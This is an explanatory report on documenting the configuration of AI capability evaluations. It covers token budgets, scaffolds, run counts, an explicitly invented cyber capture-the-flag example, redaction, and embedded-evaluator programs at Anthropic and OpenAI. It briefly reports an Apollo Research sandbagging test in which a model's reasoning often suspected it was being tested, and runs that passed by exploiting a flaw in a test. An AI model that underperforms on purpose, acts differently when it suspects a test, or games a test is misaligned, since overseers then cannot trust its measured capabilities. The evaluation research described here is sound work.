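Tests of dangerous capabilities need repeated runs just as much, because evaluators cannot estimate pass@k well without them. A table showing the result of every run on every task would let readers calculate reliability and the chance of at least one success.

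### Recording how the evaluator chose the settings

A final configuration does not show how many others the evaluator tried. Under the network's guide, evaluators should therefore record the settings they discarded and why, and tag each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. With these records, a reviewer could tell whether an evaluator had run the final test several times and reported only one result.

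The guide also recommends dividing the questions into separate sets before adjusting anything. The evaluator first explores with two to five questions, then uses 70% to 80% to tune prompts and settings and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. METR likewise chooses scaffolds on a development set.

This protects against choosing settings that happen to suit the test questions, but it makes the final score less precise. In the earlier example of 100 tasks and a score of 60%, keeping only 25 tasks for the final test would double the standard error from 4.9 to 9.8 points.

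The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in the tuning set matters more than its share of the benchmark. For a small benchmark, an evaluator could tune on questions from a similar test and keep the whole benchmark for the final score.

OpenAI adds checks for behavior that can distort a score, citing an example from Apollo Research. To test whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly, Apollo told it that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. The scores alone would have been more reassuring than the full evidence. An outside evaluator needs access to the model's reasoning to repeat this check, so a report should state whether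 the evaluator had that access.

SecureBio's account of AEF-1 focuses more on access. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, and another without safety training or filters. It reports which versions it received, how long it had them, and whether limited access could have affected its judgment. These details help readers tell whether the model could not do a task or the evaluator lacked the access needed to find out.

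### Who wrote the texts and who has to follow them

None of these five texts is binding, and their writers have different interests. Several of STREAM's authors work at METR and SecureBio, which test models for developers. Fuller reports would make these evaluators' work easier and help them check developers' claims. STREAM also encourages developers to have outsiders vouch for details the developers cannot publish, which could bring evaluators more work. These interests may help explain why STREAM's criteria call for more disclosure than developers had been providing, but they don't make the criteria less reasonable.

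OpenAI wrote its list for organizations that test OpenAI's models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is a sensible precaution against weak scaffolds, because many customers use Codex, but it also makes an OpenAI product part of the standard method. METR's results with GPT-5 suggest that Codex is not always the strongest scaffold. OpenAI also makes all its reporting recommendations "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which is a broad exception.

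Government bodies wrote the other two guides. NIST based its draft partly on its work with leading US AI companies. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. Government institutes test models themselves and often depend on companies for early access, so they may hesitate to recommend rules that companies would refuse. The network also doesn't specify what evaluators with little money should record first.

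AEF-1 is a set of rules that evaluators wrote for themselves, including rules about money. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment, but refuses payment that depends on the result. TPC auditors work under a similar rule. SecureBio also discloses its funding in every public report.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further for the companies that sign it. According to the network's guide, an appendix to its safety chapter requires them to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. Internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity means that the result carries over to real use. Evaluators can hardly show that a result is reproducible without recording the configuration, so the requirement indirectly covers most of the settings in the table.

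Evaluators have not agreed on whether everyone should use the same report template. The UK AI Security Institute lists the flexibility of templates among the questions left open by a meeting of the network. A fixed template makes omissions easy to spot, but one designed for multiple-choice questions would have no place to record compaction or a mid-run change of model.

### What evaluators should withhold

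A complete public report could help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous questions and answers and for techniques that get past safeguards. It also recommends keeping some harmless test questions private, because developers might otherwise train models on them.

The institute suggests giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get enough to understand the result, such as a general description of the questions and how the evaluator checked them. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer might receive a full account of each weakness to help fix it.

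McCaslin and colleagues propose something similar for model reports. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes a statement from that body. Drawing partly on guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, they also recommend including an example question with the dangerous parts blacked out. Readers could then see whether a test required a fact or a full laboratory procedure without learning how to carry it out.

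Such a statement is useful only if it is specific. Readers could not tell from "An outside expert reviewed our elicitation" whether the expert had checked the token limit. It would be better to confirm that the developer used a named token budget, that most runs ended before reaching it, and that the expert read a sample of the transcripts.

A developer that decides what to remove from a report can also hide unfavorable results. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports before publication, but does not let them remove unfavorable findings. If SecureBio withholds something, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Readers of a developer's own model report have no such protection unless an outsider has seen the full version.

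Most of the inference configuration is safe to publish. An attacker learns almost nothing from the temperature, the host or the number of runs. The prompts of a working jailbreak could help an attacker, as could a scaffold like the one AISI built to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards. Some details are borderline, such as the token limit at which a hacking attempt becomes cheapest, but an attacker could find this limit with a few experiments. A developer that withholds its token budget or reasoning effort for safety reasons should therefore explain what harm publishing it would do.

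## A configuration record for a cyber evaluation, worked through

The evaluation, models and numbers in the record below are invented, although the cost per run is close to what AISI reported for similar tests. An outside evaluator gives 50 capture-the-flag tasks to Model A, which a company is about to release, and to Model B, its predecessor. The evaluator runs each model five times per task under shared conditions, then runs Model A five more times per task at best effort, the equivalent of SPEC's peak score.

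| Field | Value requested | Value observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Compare A with B under shared conditions; estimate the best A can do | Unchanged since the evaluator registered the plan on October 5, 2026 |
| Checkpoint and dates | A-0930 and B-0412, October 12 to 23 | The API returned these names except in the 9 runs listed under routing. Last repeat run on October 26. The company says it will release A-0930, which the evaluator could not check |
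| Reasoning effort | Shared: high. Best effort: max | Average reasoning tokens per run: A 400,000, B 300,000, A at best effort 1.1 million |
| Routing | Direct access to each model, no fallback | A monitor passed 9 of A's shared runs to an older model |
| Token budget per run | Shared: 10 million. Best effort: 50 million | Average use: A 6.3 million, B 5.5 million, A at best effort 17 million. Runs that hit the limit: 98, 100 and 64 |
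| Scaffold and version | Shared: the evaluator's ReAct scaffold, 1.4. Best effort: the best of three scaffolds on 10 separate practice tasks | Shared: 1.4 throughout. Best effort: a scaffold with compaction, 0.9 |
| Tools | Command line and Python, no internet | As requested; the network log shows no outside connections |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, no seed | As requested |
| Host | The company's API | The company's API; chips, precision and serving software unknown |
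| Safeguards | Off | Off, except for the monitor in the 9 runs above; no refusals |
| Runs | 5 per task: 250 per model, plus 250 at best effort | 750 complete runs |
| Scoring | Share of runs that submit the correct string within the budget (pass@1) | As requested; 8 runs found the string through a flaw in the test and count as failures |
| Excluded or failed runs | Repeat any run that a crash or fallback spoils | Repeated 7 crashed runs and the 9 with a fallback; dropped none |

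Without the third column, the evaluator would have credited Model A with nine runs that an older model finished. The evaluator also uses the column to record unknowns, such as the numerical precision used on the company's servers.

### The results

| | Model B, shared | Model A, shared | Model A, best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 80 of 250 | 110 of 250 | 150 of 250 |
| Score (pass@1) | 32% | 44% | 60% |
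| 95% interval | 21% to 43% | 32% to 56% | 48% to 72% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of five runs | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| Score at half the token budget | 30% | 40% | 57.6% |
| Total cost | $960 | $1,100 | $3,000 |
| Cost per success | $12 | $10 | $20 |

To get the intervals, the evaluator first calculates a success rate for each task. Under shared conditions, Model A failed all five runs on 20 tasks and succeeded in all five on 14. It solved the other 16 tasks one to four times each. The 50 success rates have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the margin of error is

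1.96 × 0.43/√50 ≈ 12 points

Treating the 250 runs as independent would have given a margin of only 6 points.

The intervals for A and B overlap, but a task-by-task comparison is more precise. A leads by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 8 if the per-task differences in success rate have a standard deviation of 0.30. Model A is very probably better at tasks like these.

None of the three curves had flattened. Model A gained 4 points from the last doubling of its shared budget and 2.4 points from the last doubling at best effort. These gains equal about 13 and 8 points per tenfold increase in budget, far above the 1-point limit for a flat curve in AISI's study.

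The best-effort setup produced 40 more successes for an extra $1,900, or about $48 each. An attacker who would accept any target is better off with the cheaper setup, but one who needs a particular hard target might pay for the best-effort setup.

### Three fields removed

If the evaluator left out the token budget, readers would still see a best-effort score of 60% and 14 tasks that Model A never solved. But they could not tell that 64 of the 100 failed runs had stopped at the token limit, or that scores were still rising at that limit. They therefore could not conclude that 60% is a lower bound, and the company could present the 14 tasks as beyond the model's ability.

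Leaving out the reasoning effort would undermine the comparison between the models. In the ArgGYM tests, two of the five models in the earlier table gained 8 points or more between medium effort and their highest setting. If Model B had run at medium and Model A at high, the difference in effort could account for most of A's 12-point lead.

The scoring rule matters because Model A scored 60% on two different measures. That was its pass@1 at best effort and also its pass@5 under shared conditions, where it solved 30 of the 50 tasks at least once. A reader who saw only "shared 44%, best effort 60%" could not tell whether a stronger configuration had helped or the evaluator had only changed how many attempts counted.

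### A paper that lists its own gaps

Real records often have more gaps than this. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (Mohr, Dujany and Freitas, 2026) used four language models to turn plain-language questions into database queries. It states that its run summaries omit the exact model versions, request dates, serving software, precision, context and output limits, temperature, seed and reasoning settings. Those omissions affect five of the 13 fields in the record above: checkpoint and dates, effort, budget, sampling and host.

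Mohr and colleagues also declined to fill the gaps with documented defaults. For example, OpenAI's documentation lists a dated version of GPT-5.5, but they did not assume that their requests went to that version. They dropped one experiment because its recorded budgets conflicted with other settings.

They mainly conclude that a better method for finding the relevant parts of a database improved every model's answers on two test sets. Because they compared each model with itself, using the same prompts, the missing settings affect this conclusion less than they would affect a ranking of the four models. Readers still have to assume that the unrecorded settings stayed the same within each comparison. They make no claim about equal budgets or cost efficiency.

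Few papers disclose this much. Verma cites a survey of machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Only about 36% of the papers that released no code named the serving software.

### Formats that could carry the record

Software could fill in much of the third column. Inspect, the AISI framework that METR also uses, logs the prompts, the model's replies, the scores and the configuration. But it cannot log what the company's API doesn't reveal, such as the precision of the weights.

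*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) builds on a shared format called Every Eval Ever, which converts logs from Inspect and other evaluation frameworks into one structure. A community repository collects the results. The format has fields for temperature, top-p, the token limit, the prompt template, reasoning settings, and whether the developer or an outsider ran the test.

Evaluation Cards combine these run data with descriptions of the benchmark and the model. Each card shows four signals of how far readers can rely on a result. Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results from 5,816 models.

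| Signal | What it checks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether the data include the temperature and token limit, plus the scaffold, plan and limits for agents | 96.5% of results lacked at least one of these |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields the data fill in for a benchmark | The median benchmark had 10.7% |
| Provenance | Who reported the result, and what known risks the benchmark carries | Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs |
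| Comparability | Whether scores differ by more than 5% between setups or reporters | 94 of 181 groups with results from several organizations did (52%) |

For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation plan and limits were empty in every case. On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders' results filled 16.6% of the basic reproducibility fields and the developers' results filled none. The data come largely from leaderboards and converted logs, so some of the missing values may be in papers or system cards, where a reader comparing scores would have to look for them.

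The comparability signal does not account for chance. Model A's results vary enough that two teams with identical configurations and one run per task would get scores more than 5 points apart about 38% of the time. With five runs per task, this would fall to about 5%. Readers who see a flag should therefore check the number of runs before looking for a difference in setup.

The cards also omit pilot runs and advance commitments, which an evaluator should record. They leave these to separate registration systems, so the practice tasks used to choose Model A's best scaffold would need their own document. The cards have a field for linking to a registered plan, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks.

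### Checking a private or withdrawn model

While Model A is publicly available, anyone with API access can check part of the record by repeating some runs, although the public version will normally have safeguards. Outsiders can no longer do this once the company withdraws the model, so Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to older models after newer versions replace them.

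Logs can partly make up for a missing model. Verma distinguishes a configuration record from a "replay bundle", which adds the outputs, the order of requests, the random states and a copy of the software environment. Without the weights, nobody can replay the runs, but a reviewer can still rescore the saved outputs, for instance by counting as successes the eight runs that exploited a flaw in the test.

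Verma also recommends storing a hash of each log, a short code computed from the file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. A company could publish the hash with its score and keep the log private. An auditor could later confirm that the log had not changed, although a matching hash would not show that the log was accurate or complete when the hash was made.

An outsider cannot confirm which checkpoint ran under the name A-0930, what precision the servers used, or whether the company discarded other runs, but someone working in the company's offices might be able to.

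### Embedded evaluators and legal audits

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

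Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to state where a conclusion depended on redacted material. Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies and states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

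A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter dated December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI has a similar program with narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that the team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

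Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff can read raw reasoning and many transcripts from past evaluations. They accept no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

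Critics argue that the program falls well short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also finds that the program does not meet Altman's pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners.

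Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects more broadly that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can end its access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection is serious if METR is treated as a regulator, but weaker for a narrow task such as comparing a log with a configuration record, where a second reviewer could more easily detect a wrong answer. A company could still prevent the comparison by ending METR's access.

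None of these programs mainly checks the configuration of capability tests. Transluce's comes closest, because it covers the quality of OpenAI's evaluations and includes their transcripts. But under the program's publication terms, Transluce could not publish the results in a record like the one above if OpenAI treated the version without safeguards as internal-only.

Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A TPC auditor can repeat a test before the sponsor publishes it, but an annual auditor may arrive after the company has withdrawn the model. The auditor could then check a configuration only if the developer had kept complete logs.

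### Cost, trade secrets and dangerous details

The invented evaluation costs $5,060 in model use, most of it for the best-effort runs. Recording the settings adds almost nothing, and Verma describes the effect of documentation on running costs as negligible. Running each task once would cut the bill to about $1,000 and raise the margin of error on Model A's shared score only from 12 to 14 points. But the evaluator could no longer estimate pass@5 or tell whether the model solves the same tasks each time. An evaluator with little money should reduce the number of runs before leaving fields out of the record, and should report the reduction.

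Staff time is a more serious burden. Someone has to read transcripts and investigate oddities such as the nine fallback runs. Reuel and colleagues note that people have rarely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, which is a good reason to generate most of the record from logs. Companies also need staff to supervise outsiders, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation.

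Trade secrets justify withholding some of the record but not most of it. The evaluator chose the tasks, scaffold and number of runs, and paying customers can generally see how many tokens they use. The numerical precision the servers use, an internal checkpoint or the company's own scaffold could be commercially valuable, but companies can show these to an evaluator without publishing them. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. White concedes in the letter that the public then has to trust the evaluator. A company that withholds a field should mark it as withheld and state whether an outsider has seen the value.

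The table contains no dangerous details, but it supports the comparison between the models and shows that the best-effort score is a lower bound. The evaluator can give the transcripts and the best-effort scaffold's prompts to a government institute and publish only the scaffold's version number and the hashes of the logs.
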